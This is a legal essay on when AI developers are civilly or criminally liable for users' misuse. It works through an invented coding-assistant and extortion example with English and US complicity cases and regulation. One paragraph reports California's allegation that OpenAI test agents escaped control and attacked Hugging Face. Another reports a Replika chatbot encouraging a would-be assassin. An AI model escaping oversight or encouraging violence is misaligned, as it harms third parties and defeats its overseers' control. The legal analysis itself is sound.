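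In *Fish and Fish v Sea Shepherd* (2015), environmental activists had damaged a fish farm's cages in the Mediterranean and released its tuna. The farm's owner sued, among others, a British charity that had raised less than £2,000 for the campaign. The UK Supreme Court asked whether the charity had given more than trivial help with the wrong, as part of a common design with the activists. It held, by three votes to two, that the charity's contribution was too small.

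*Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024) added a requirement of knowledge. A clothing company had infringed a rival's trade marks, which is a civil wrong even if the infringer acts innocently. The rival also sued two of the company's directors, but the Supreme Court held that they were not liable as accessories because they had not known the essential facts that made the company's conduct wrongful. This resembles the criminal case about the solicitors who did not know about the extra £250.

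Extortion is a civil wrong as well as a crime, so these rules could apply to the coding assistant example. The company in version 3 probably shares a common design with the extortionist. The company in version 2 knows the essential facts, but the Amstrad case suggests that knowingly supplying the extortionist is not enough without a shared plan. The company in version 1 neither knows those facts nor shares a plan. Even when only money is at stake, English judges distinguish between joining in a wrong and failing to guard against it. This distinction supports counting foreseeability only towards a developer's liability for its own carelessness.

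### Foreseeable misuse as a regulatory duty

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's duties before anything goes wrong depend partly on what misuse is foreseeable. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems. The term matters mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers must assess and manage the risks of such misuse, describe the known risks in the instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Most of these duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay them.

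A provider that neglects these duties breaches the Act even if nobody misuses the system. The breach does not make the provider a party to any crime committed with the system.

A coding assistant would not normally be high-risk, but the model behind it might fall under separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

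In a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Arnold proposes similar duties for American developers. They would have to look for capabilities that people could misuse and build safeguards that "cannot be easily removed". Developers would find the second requirement hard to meet for a model that anyone can download and alter.

Regulation can also help victims who sue. According to Lawfare, an American legal publication, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that sort of harm. Failing to follow industry safety standards can count against a developer too.

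### The suits against OpenAI

Two American states have brought civil suits against OpenAI. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts and names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its claims include unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

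The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit before safety, released a product that encourages self-harm and violence, and told users the product was safe. The state is also conducting a criminal investigation.

The case moved to a federal court over the summer, but a judge there returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). A criminal court could hardly impose such an order before a conviction.

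California's November 2026 suit concerns a different danger. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, and it is still at an early stage.

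No user told those agents to attack Hugging Face, so California does not have to explain why OpenAI should be liable for a criminal's free choice. Florida avoids this problem in its deception claims, which depend on what OpenAI told the public, but for its negligence claim it may have to explain why OpenAI should be liable when users chose to be violent.

Private suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University involve user misuse more directly. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss that claim and others. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT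 Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI also argues that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

The widow rejects OpenAI's constitutional free-speech defense, but that defense may be a serious obstacle in the United States. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes it as unresolved whether the constitution protects speech that helps people commit crimes, such as instructions for building a bomb. It suggests that a speaker might be liable for distributing such material knowingly, but probably not negligently. If that is right, American law may require knowledge even when the only remedy is damages.

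### Liability without fault

Some writers would hold developers liable whether or not they were careless. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* notes that American law already imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting. A blasting company must pay if debris damages somebody's house, even if it took every precaution. If advanced AI remains dangerous even when handled carefully, then under the same rule victims would not have to prove what the developer did wrong.

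The blasting analogy fits runaway agents better than misuse, because flying debris is an accident of the blasting itself, whereas extortion depends on somebody's decision to commit it. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on an internet forum, argues, however, that somebody is practically certain to misuse a widely available product, so telling users to behave will not work and the design has to be safer. In the comments, one contributor proposes that the makers or sellers of guns should pay most of the damages for their customers' crimes. Another agrees that somebody else should be liable when the culprit cannot pay, but sees no clear reason why it should be the manufacturer.

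Under the post's own principles, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply would pay for it. That is hardly ever the manufacturer of a kitchen knife, but it may well be the company that makes the coding assistant, if a filter costs less than better security at thousands of small firms.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, proposes a narrower form of liability. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would suit an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would probably not cover the extortionist's ransomware, since he intended his attack.

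Strict liability in England is currently limited. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective physical products, such as a robot, but probably not an AI system supplied purely as software. The Law Commission is reviewing this. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the English position with the AI Act and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must still show that the product was defective, but a developer cannot reduce its liability just because a third party also contributed to the damage. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help the small firm in the example.

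### Would a rich company care?

Whether damages lead a company to prevent misuse depends less on its wealth than on its chance of having to pay them. A common objection is that a rich company will treat damages as a cost of doing business. But suppose a better filter would cost £1 million a year and prevent £3 million of losses from extortion. A company that had to pay for all those losses would save £2 million by installing the filter, however rich it was. If victims recovered only a tenth of their losses, the company would expect to pay £300,000 and would save £700,000 by leaving the filter out.

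The chance that a developer will have to pay damages to victims may be small. Many victims of extortion keep quiet, and some of those who sue would lose under the rules on duty, causation and financial loss. State suits can help because penalties and injunctions do not depend on each victim coming forward. English courts can also award exemplary damages, which go beyond compensation, against a defendant that calculated its profit would exceed what it would have to pay.

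Criminal law has the same problem, because it also usually punishes companies with fines. Criminal law's main advantages are that it can send executives to prison and that a conviction damages a company's reputation more than a payment alone does.

### Blame for grave harm

Civil law is a poor way to express blame. A company can usually settle a claim without admitting anything, and even a judgment against it may mean only that it was careless. That much blame seems about right if the company in version 1 overlooked a cheap safeguard, but it is too little for version 2, where the staff knew what their customer was doing and kept taking his money. People who prefer civil law for careless developers can still support criminal offences for those who knowingly help criminals.

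Civil law is harder to defend as the only remedy when a company is grossly careless about a risk of mass death. The company may not intend to help anyone commit a crime or know of any particular criminal, yet compensating the victims' families would seem a feeble response. One reply is that Parliament could make serious breaches of safety rules crimes in their own right.

### Contracts and insurance

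Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that software companies sell their products "as-is" and disclaim all liability in contracts that consumers have little power to negotiate. American courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products but have mostly let them stand for software.

These terms give developers less protection against claims by victims of misuse. The small firm never agreed to the coding assistant's terms, so it can still sue despite them. A clause requiring the extortionist to reimburse the developer would be valid but probably worthless. English law also prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their own negligence. Contracts matter more between companies, since a model's developer may be able to shift the cost to a smaller business that builds an application on the model.

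Insurance would let a developer spread the cost, which might weaken its incentive to be careful, but an insurer has its own reasons to inspect safeguards and charge more for a risky release. Insurance also makes victims more likely to be paid. The contributor who wanted gun sellers to pay for their customers' crimes thought a product was too dangerous to sell if the seller could not insure the public against those crimes.

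That test is attractive for ordinary crime but may fail for a catastrophe. A company can pay damages only up to the value of its assets and insurance, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Compensation also does little for people who have died. For harm on that scale, a regulator that can stop a release in advance would protect the public better than a court that awards damages afterwards.

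## Whether knowingly supplying a tool counts as intending to assist

In version 2 of the coding assistant example, the staff know that a customer is an extortionist and keep serving him, although none of them wants his crimes to succeed. If this counts as intending to assist him, the intention rule is tougher on developers than it sounds, which reduces the need for a foresight standard or new offences. If it does not, the rule excuses people who sell to criminals purely for the money. English judges have mostly treated such sellers as accessories, while American federal courts have usually required proof that the seller was trying to help.

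### The overloaded lorry

In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), the leading English case on suppliers, a driver filled his lorry with coal at one of the Board's collieries and took it to the weighbridge, where the operator told him it was nearly four tons overweight. The driver said he would risk it. The operator gave him a ticket that recorded the weight and served as a delivery note. The driver then took the lorry onto a public road, which was an offence at that weight. The Board was convicted of aiding and abetting him and lost its appeal.

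As Dyson points out, the operator was neutral about the offence. The driver could have parked the lorry without using a public road, but the operator believed that the driver would use one.

Devlin J explained that indifference was no defence. A man who sells a gun for use in a murder may care only about the price, and not whether the victim lives or dies, but he can still be an accessory. Someone who supplies a thing essential to a crime is guilty if he does so "knowingly and with intent to aid". That phrase seems to require intention as well as knowledge, but Devlin J apparently thought that the intention would normally follow if the seller knew what the thing was for and chose to supply it.

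The Board had loaded the coal before anyone knew the load was too heavy, so its guilt depended on what the operator did afterwards. Devlin J treated the sale as incomplete until the weighing, which made releasing the lorry an act of assistance. If the coal had already belonged to the customer, the operator would only have failed to stop him leaving with his own property.

Slade J dissented. He agreed that an accessory must know the essential facts of the crime, but thought the accessory must also use that knowledge to assist or at least encourage the offender. He considered passive acquiescence enough only if the accused had the power to control the offender and was present at the offence, and nobody from the Board was in the lorry when it reached the road.

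Slade J's approach would do little to help the company in version 2. The company does more than acquiesce, because its system answers the extortionist's requests and writes code for him. Later judges have also been less strict about presence. In a case reported in 1997, the Court of Appeal accepted that a haulage company could be an accessory if it knew its drivers were falsifying their records and chose not to stop them. The court still quashed the conviction, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury.

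Glanville Williams, a leading twentieth-century English criminal lawyer, called Devlin J's judgment "a specimen of extraordinarily poor judicial thinking". The UK Supreme Court nevertheless relied on the decision in *Jogee* for the rule that an accessory must intend to assist.

### A suicide booklet and contraceptive advice

In two cases from the 1980s, the courts were more favourable to suppliers. *Attorney General v Able* (1984) concerned a booklet in which a voluntary euthanasia society described ways to end one's life. Suicide was no longer a crime, but helping someone to commit it was. The Attorney General asked the High Court to declare that supplying the booklet was unlawful, and Woolf J refused. He thought the society would commit an offence only if it intended the booklet to help someone who was contemplating suicide, gave it to such a person while it had that intention, and so helped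 or encouraged that person to make an attempt.

The society's position in *Able* is closer to an AI developer's than a gun seller's is. The society supplied the same text to many readers and could expect some of them to act on it. *Able* suggests that this expectation alone is not enough to make a supplier guilty, but that a supplier can be guilty in a particular case even if most of what it does is lawful.

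In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), a mother challenged government guidance that in some circumstances allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice and treatment to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. One argument against the guidance was that the doctor would be helping a man commit the crime of having sex with a girl under 16. A majority of the House of Lords upheld the guidance, and Lord Scarman said that a doctor who exercised clinical judgement in good faith did not have a guilty mind.

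But a doctor might be almost certain that the sex would continue, so it is hard to see how he differs from Devlin J's gun seller if knowledge is all that matters. Intending to assist may mean having the purpose of assisting, and the doctor's purpose was to protect the girl. But the gun seller's purpose was to make money, so he would be innocent too. It seems more likely that the judges thought the doctor had a good reason to act, and treated this as a matter of intention because complicity law offered no obvious defence of acting reasonably.

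If so, *Gillick* could help a developer that kept serving a criminal for a good reason, such as a request from the police, but would not help one that merely wanted his subscription fee.

### What Jogee says about suppliers

The judges in *Jogee* were mainly concerned with groups who commit violence together, but they also discussed suppliers. They said that a person who is aware that an offence is going to happen and "deliberately assists its commission" is an accessory. They added that someone can intentionally help with an offence without positively intending it to take place. Their possible example was an arms supplier, who may not know at the time what the buyer will do.

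In another example, a man supplies a weapon to somebody who has no lawful purpose in having it. He intends to give that person the means to commit a crime but has no further interest in what happens, or even in whether the person uses the weapon. He still has the necessary intention. The judges added that trial judges will sometimes need to remind juries that intention differs from desire.

The House of Lords had taken a similar view in 1975 of a man who drove a gunman to a place where he knew the gunman meant to murder a police officer. Leaving aside any defence of duress, such a driver could be an accessory even if he was "horrified" by the plan. Under these cases, the company in version 2 cannot defend itself simply by showing that it hoped the extortionist would stop.

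But the weapon example is limited because it assumes that the supplier intended to help, without explaining how a jury would know that. The recipient also has no lawful purpose for the weapon, whereas a customer of a coding assistant may use it to repair his website as well as to write ransomware.

How much this limit protects the company depends on what its staff know. If they know only that a customer makes his living from extortion, he may still have lawful purposes for the account, and the example does not fit. If they can see him asking for code that locks other people's files, and they know he uses it on victims, he has no lawful purpose for that code. It would be odd if his lawful requests, such as help with his website, gave the company a defence.

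The company might have a stronger argument under the rule, illustrated by the borrowed bicycle, that an accessory must intend to help the principal act with the state of mind the crime requires. Ormerod and Laird state the rule more strictly, requiring the accessory to intend that the principal have that state of mind. The company has no such intention in any ordinary sense, since it would prefer that its customer give up extortion and remain a paying customer.

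Dyson suggests that believing the principal will act with the required state of mind may be enough. This seems sensible, because otherwise Devlin J's gun seller could escape liability because he did not care whether his customer was a murderer or a collector. Nothing in *Jogee* suggests that the judges wanted that result.

### Knowledge, virtual certainty and purpose

*Jogee* did not settle whether knowledge can amount to an intention to assist or is only evidence of it. The broadest reading of *Gamble* is that a supplier intends to assist if he deliberately hands something over, knowing or believing that the recipient will use it for a crime. A narrower view borrows the *Woollin* test and requires the supplier to have realised that he was virtually certain to be assisting. The narrowest view is that knowledge is only ever evidence, and the jury must still decide whether the supplier meant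 to help.

Applying *Woollin* to suppliers is awkward because it is unclear what has to be virtually certain. The company can be almost sure that ransomware code will help an extortionist if he attacks somebody, but it may be less sure that he will attack anybody, since the police might arrest him first. Even the weighbridge operator could not be virtually certain that the driver would take the lorry onto the road.

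Dyson thinks prosecutors will seldom need *Woollin* in complicity cases. Judges rarely give the *Woollin* direction, and it is hard to explain to a jury. A prosecutor can simply argue that the defendant intended to help, and use the defendant's knowledge as evidence of that intention.

The choice between these three views probably matters less in practice than in theory. If the company's staff discussed the customer's victims in their emails and then renewed his subscription, a jury could convict under any of them. The views diverge more when the supplier had a respectable reason to continue or had poor information about the customer.

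The best argument for requiring purpose is that ordinary sellers should not have to police their customers. If knowledge is enough, a shopkeeper who overhears a customer planning a burglary has to refuse to sell him a torch or risk a conviction for burglary. Nervous sellers may also turn away innocent customers who merely look suspicious. AI companies could similarly close the accounts of security researchers whose requests look like those of criminals.

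However, a rule based on actual knowledge does not require sellers to investigate their customers, and suspicion alone does not satisfy it. Once the shopkeeper knows about the burglary, losing one sale seems a small burden. The argument from ordinary trade is much stronger against a foresight standard, which would cover sellers who only suspected a crime.

### Purpose in American criminal law

The American preference for purpose goes back to *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Joseph Peoni sold counterfeit banknotes in the Bronx to a man who resold them to someone else. A jury convicted Peoni as an accessory to the last buyer's possession of the notes, but a federal appeals court reversed the conviction because Peoni, once paid, did not care who spent them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accessory must take part in a crime as something he wishes to bring about, and must "seek by his action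 to make it succeed".

Another appeals court took a view closer to the English one in 1940. It said that a man who sold a gun knowing it was for a murder would hardly escape conviction by proving that he had charged full price. The Supreme Court later adopted Hand's test, but some disagreement remained. In 1985 a third appeals court held that knowledge could be enough for very serious crimes such as murder. Under that rule, a gun dealer who knew of the buyer's plan could be an accessory, but a shop that sold a dress to a prostitute would not be.

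The Supreme Court considered suppliers in two conspiracy cases. In 1940 it ruled in favour of people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. But in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine by post than his patients could need. The authorities had warned the company that some doctors were buying from it in this way, and it had encouraged bulk orders with discounts. The court thought selling a restricted drug was different from selling sugar, and that the long and profitable relationship showed the company had joined the doctor's illegal business.

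*Direct Sales* shows how knowledge can help to prove purpose. A single sale to a known criminal may mean only that the seller did not care. Years of large sales, on special terms that make sense only for an illegal trade, are stronger evidence that the seller wanted that trade to continue.

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a drug deal ended with someone firing a gun. The Supreme Court held that a participant could be guilty of aiding the gun offence only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away. It reasoned that someone who actively takes part in a crime, knowing its full nature, has the required intent. But in a footnote the court declined to decide whether the same is true of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the gun. The court has never settled whether Devlin J's gun seller would be guilty under federal law.

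### Internet piracy and the indifferent supplier

The most recent American ruling on knowing suppliers came in a civil case over music piracy, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies had sued an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, the provider had received 163,148 notices linking its customers' connections to piracy. Its policy was to send warnings, suspend service and, after 13 notices, consider cutting the customer off. It had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, but it said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

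On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. Six of them joined Justice Thomas's opinion, under which a supplier is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the supplier encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. The opinion cited a 1911 case in which the court had said that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" about the buyer's plans was not enough, which is nearly the opposite of what Devlin J had said about his gun seller.

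Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than fifty years. Under that test, a supplier was liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had gone too far. She pointed out that an internet provider could now, without liability, sell a connection to a man who told it that another provider had cut him off after years of piracy. She would have applied the general law of aiding and abetting, under which knowledge can sometimes establish intent. For example, someone who gives another person a gun, certain that he will shoot somebody with it, can intend to aid the shooting without wanting it to happen.

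But she thought the knowledge had to be specific, and relied on two earlier decisions. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs argued that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by hosting and promoting Islamic State material. The court rejected the claim because the companies had not treated the group specially and were only remotely connected to the attack. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued gun manufacturers whose weapons had reached drug cartels. The court had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But it rejected the claim because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales, and the manufacturers sold through distributors without favouring the rogue dealers.

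Cox had a similar gap in its knowledge. It could tell from a notice which connection somebody had used, but not whether the pirate was the subscriber, a relative or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Sotomayor thought that Cox was at most indifferent to the piracy, which was not enough to show intent to assist it.

These civil cases do not establish when a supplier is guilty of a crime, and the majority's rule in *Cox* is about copyright. Still, the court in *Taamneh* drew on criminal cases, and it would be strange if a criminal court convicted a supplier on weaker proof of intent than a civil court requires to award damages.

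Sotomayor's approach is closer to English law than the majority's. She and Devlin J would both allow a court to convict, or hold liable, a supplier who knew exactly what a particular recipient was going to do. They may differ mainly over how certain the supplier has to be.

### Language models

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) considered how American law might apply to language models. They took prompts that testers use to find dangerous behaviour, such as a request for a detailed plan to launder money without detection, and compared the possible answers with three kinds of speech for which a human speaker might be liable: defamation, speech that causes a death, and speech that forms part of a crime. They found "many roadblocks" to holding anyone liable, and treated the defendant's state of mind as a separate problem.

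A language model can produce harmful text unlike anything in its training data. A gun seller knows he is handing over a gun, but an AI company's staff may never have seen the ransomware its assistant wrote for a customer. As Henderson and colleagues note, AI systems do not act consciously or with purpose, so a court would have to find the guilty mind in the company or its staff. Often nobody there will have known about the request until after the crime.

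Henderson and colleagues did not think this justified general immunity for AI developers, but they also opposed broad liability. They wanted the law to take into account how a system works and to encourage investment in particular safety measures.

More recent writing is firmer about requiring intent. According to Just Security, knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough for aiding and abetting. Prosecutors would look for deliberate choices that helped criminals, such as setting up a model so that it more readily produces prohibited material, teaching users to get around safeguards, or building a customer base made up largely of criminals. This view rests partly on the failed prosecution of FedEx and the successful one of Backpage. The prediction seems fair, although *Rosemond* left open the question of knowing suppliers.

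In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, Mann can imagine lawyers citing *Cox* in disputes about "errant AI actors" that nobody intended to go astray. The decision would be at least as useful to a developer whose customers deliberately misuse its system. But an internet provider knows little about what its customers do and has little direct control over it. Requests to the coding assistant pass through the company's own systems, and the company, or at least its system, writes the ransomware. A court could accept everything in *Cox* and still think this company was more deeply involved than an internet provider.

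### Wilful blindness

A developer cannot always avoid knowledge by refusing to look. American and English law both recognise wilful blindness, and the US Supreme Court set out the American test in a 2011 patent case. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for relevant patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is highly likely to be true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

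Suppose that in version 2 the company's monitoring team had seen strong signs of extortion on one account, and a manager had told them to stop reading that customer's requests. The manager would probably be wilfully blind. A company that never reads its customers' requests because it promised them privacy would probably not be wilfully blind, since it knows that some of its customers are likely to be criminals but does not strongly suspect a particular customer and then avoid finding out more.

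However, wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge. In England, a prosecutor who proves it has most of what he needs to show an intention to assist. In an American case that requires purpose, he must also prove that the defendant wanted to help the crime succeed. A manager who would rather not know may only want to avoid trouble.

### Advertising to extortionists

In version 3 the company would very probably be guilty in both countries. It advertised an extortion tool to people who extort money. Under English law this is strong evidence that it intended to help. It does not matter that the company took no interest in any particular attack, because the supplier in the Supreme Court's weapon example took none either.

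An American prosecutor would have to show that the company wanted its customers' extortion to succeed. Its advertisements offered a way to commit extortion more effectively, so a defence that it wanted only subscription fees would be weak. In *Cox*, the majority distinguished the internet provider from file-sharing companies that had promoted their software as a tool for piracy. The company in version 3 resembles the file-sharing companies.

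The company's best argument under American law is that it never knew about the attack on the small firm. But Sotomayor noted that a supplier can be liable even without knowing of specific wrongs if its help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable", and help from a business that advertises to extortionists seems to fit that description.

### Keeping a known extortionist as a customer

In version 2, the company is probably not guilty of aiding and abetting under American federal law. It gives the extortionist the same service as everybody else, charges him the ordinary fee, and has no wish to see him succeed. As Just Security observes, it is hard to infer that a business intends to help criminals when it treats them like its other customers.

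But the company would be taking a serious risk. Cox avoided liability because of a gap in its knowledge, whereas this company's staff know which customer is the extortionist and how he uses the assistant. Sotomayor's reasoning could support liability on these facts. The risk would grow if an employee helped him repair his ransomware or exempted his account from the filters. It would also grow if he were planning a killing, since some courts might then treat knowledge alone as enough.

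An English court would probably find enough evidence for a jury to convict the company as an accessory to extortion, because the staff knew what the extortionist was doing and the company kept providing the means. The company's dislike of his crimes is not a defence, just as the weighbridge operator's neutrality was not. A developer can therefore be liable under the intention rule even if it would prefer its users to obey the law. A jury could still acquit if it decided that the company had not meant to help, perhaps because the staff were slow to act and had not actually decided to keep him as a user.

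The prosecution would also have to show that the company itself had the necessary knowledge. Dyson notes that an employer is not automatically liable for an employee's complicity, and mentions a case about waiters who helped customers drink after hours. In *Gamble* the operator was a fairly junior employee, but the Board does not seem to have disputed that his knowledge counted as its own. A software company surely would dispute this if only a support worker had known about the extortionist. Its argument would be much weaker if senior managers had discussed the account and decided to leave it open.

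When the extortionist obtained his code could matter as much as anything the managers said. If he finished the ransomware before the staff learned about him, and did not use the assistant again, the company gave him no help after it knew. Its position would be like the Coal Board's if the lorry had left before anyone weighed it. If he came back afterwards to improve the ransomware or draft his ransom demand, the company knowingly helped him with the attack.

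## Foreseeing that some unknown user will commit a crime

In version 2 of the coding assistant example, the company's staff know which customer is the extortionist, whereas in version 1 they know only that some extortionists will be among millions of ordinary users. Under English law, a person can be an accessory with only a vague idea of which crime the principal will commit. It is much less clear that a person can be an accessory with an equally vague idea of who the principal will be, and this is usually the difficulty in cases involving a large AI developer.

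### Which crime

Under *Jogee*, an intention to help with a range of crimes is enough, though people often summarise the case as requiring an intention to help with one specific crime. The cases that established that a range is enough are older than the foresight rule.

In *R v Bainbridge* (1959), burglars broke into a bank with oxygen cutting equipment that Bainbridge had bought some weeks earlier. He admitted expecting something illegal but said he did not know the details, and the Court of Appeal rejected his appeal. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases*, a supplier can be guilty if he knows that the principal intends a certain type of crime, means to help with a crime of that type, and the principal then commits one; knowing only that some illegal venture is planned is not enough. Bainbridge did not have to know which bank the burglars would choose,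 or when they would break in.

The House of Lords went a little further in *R v Maxwell (Note)* (1978). Maxwell, a member of the Ulster Volunteer Force, guided other men to an inn, where one of them left a pipe bomb in the hallway while 30 to 40 people were in the bar. The owner's son pulled out the burning fuse and threw it into the road. Maxwell told the police, "I knew something was on but nobody told me what it was." His lawyer argued that nobody can aid a crime he is ignorant of. The Lords had to decide whether it was enough that Maxwell knew the men would "probably commit" one of several offences, including the bombing. They held that it was and dismissed his appeal.

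In *Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court's example of a man who supplies a weapon includes a supplier who intends to help with "one of a range of crimes". Similarly, the section 46 charge in the case about drug-cutting chemicals was of assisting the supply of Class A or Class B drugs, without specifying which, according to the judgment on the National Archives website.

The range still has limits, which matter for products that can do almost anything. Krook describes a man who, in 2021, told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that it was impressed and later assured him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability. To convict the app's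 developer on foresight, a prosecutor would have had to show that its staff had thought of violence of roughly this kind, which they may well not have done in 2021.

The company in version 1 could not make that argument about ransomware, because its own testers produced some. It could make the argument if someone used the assistant for a crime that nobody at the company had considered, such as planning a kidnapping.

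### Which criminal

Bainbridge and Maxwell were unsure what crime the principals would commit, but each knew he was helping particular people who were planning one. The company in version 1, by contrast, has a good idea what the crime will be but doesn't know which user will commit it.

An accessory does not always have to know who the principal is. Someone who hides a gun for whichever gang member needs it next surely intends to help the one who collects it, and the company in version 3 intends to help any extortionist who answers its advertisements. But both intend to help a criminal, and after *Able*, the case about the suicide booklet, expecting to help one is probably not enough to make someone an accessory.

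The wording of the question in *Maxwell* supports the same conclusion, because it concerned an accused who knew that the principal would probably commit one of the offences. Unlike Maxwell, who could believe that about the men in the car behind him, the company cannot believe it about any ordinary user.

Help can also be too remote from the crime to make the helper complicit, as it was for the highwayman who left his companions at Hounslow. The UK Supreme Court mentioned distance in "time, place or circumstances", but Bainbridge was convicted even though weeks passed between his purchase and the burglary.

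A company that runs its own assistant would struggle to use this argument. It may have released the assistant a year ago, but the assistant wrote the ransomware when the extortionist asked for it, perhaps on the day of the attack. A developer that published a model for anyone to download has a better case, especially if other people have since removed the safeguards and the extortionist runs the altered version on his own computer. Even then, the passage of time alone would not be decisive, because a gun works just as well two years after somebody supplies it.

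### A hundred crimes among 200 million users

Krook discusses the philosopher Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that it is hard to hold manufacturers responsible for machine behavior they cannot foresee. Misuse by many people is different, because a company may be able to forecast the total amount of misuse quite well even though it cannot predict what any one user will do.

Suppose that the company in version 1 has grown to 200 million users, and that one in every 2 million will use the assistant to commit extortion once if nothing prevents it. These figures are invented. The company should expect 100 extortions. If users act independently, the chance of none is about *e*<sup>−100</sup>, which is negligible. Yet the chance that any given user will commit extortion is only 0.00005 per cent.

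Now suppose the company installs filters that stop 95 per cent of these crimes. It should still expect five crimes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−5</sup>, or 99.3 per cent. The filters have spared 95 victims, but the company is still almost certain that somebody will commit extortion with its assistant. To reduce the chance of at least one crime to 5 per cent, the filters would have to stop about 99.95 per cent of them.

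A small competitor with 20,000 similar users and no filters should expect only 0.01 crimes, so the chance of at least one is about 1 per cent.

| Company (invented figures) | Users | Crimes stopped by filters | Expected crimes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, no filters | 200 million | None | 100 | Practically 100% |
| Large, with filters | 200 million | 95% | 5 | 99.3% |
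| Small, no filters | 20,000 | None | 0.01 | 1% |

If guilt depended only on whether a company was sure that someone would misuse its product, both large companies would be guilty and the small one would not. That certainty depends mainly on how many customers a company has. Yet the small company has done nothing to protect anybody, so it is more careless than the large company it differs from most in the table.

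Real users do not act entirely independently. If a trick for getting round the filters spreads among criminals, their crimes will come in clusters, and the chance of a year with no crimes will be somewhat higher than the formula gives. The comparison would still hold, although the percentages would change.

### Certainty about a crowd

A prosecutor might still argue that the large companies intended to assist, because a jury may find that a person intended a result he knew was virtually certain. The companies could not fully answer this by saying that they did not know who the extortionist would be. A man who puts one poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf is plainly guilty of murdering the shopper who buys it, even though any particular shopper was very unlikely to do so.

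The company seems to differ from the poisoner because it is harder to say which of its acts assisted the crime. The poisoner performs one act, which is almost certain to kill somebody. The company can also be described as performing one act, releasing a product that is almost certain to help an extortionist. But it can equally be described as answering a vast number of separate requests, nearly all of them innocent. On that description, it assisted this extortion only by answering this man's requests, and when it answered them it had no particular reason to think that it was helping a criminal.

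The second description fits a hosted assistant better than a downloadable model. With a hosted assistant, the prosecution has to prove that the company assisted the extortion of this particular firm, and the ransomware came from the answers that this user received. The developer of a downloadable model does nothing more after publishing it, so the publication has to be the act of assistance, and at that point the developer was almost certain that the model would help some criminal. A developer that publishes its model therefore has a better argument about remoteness than one that hosts it, but a worse argument about intention.

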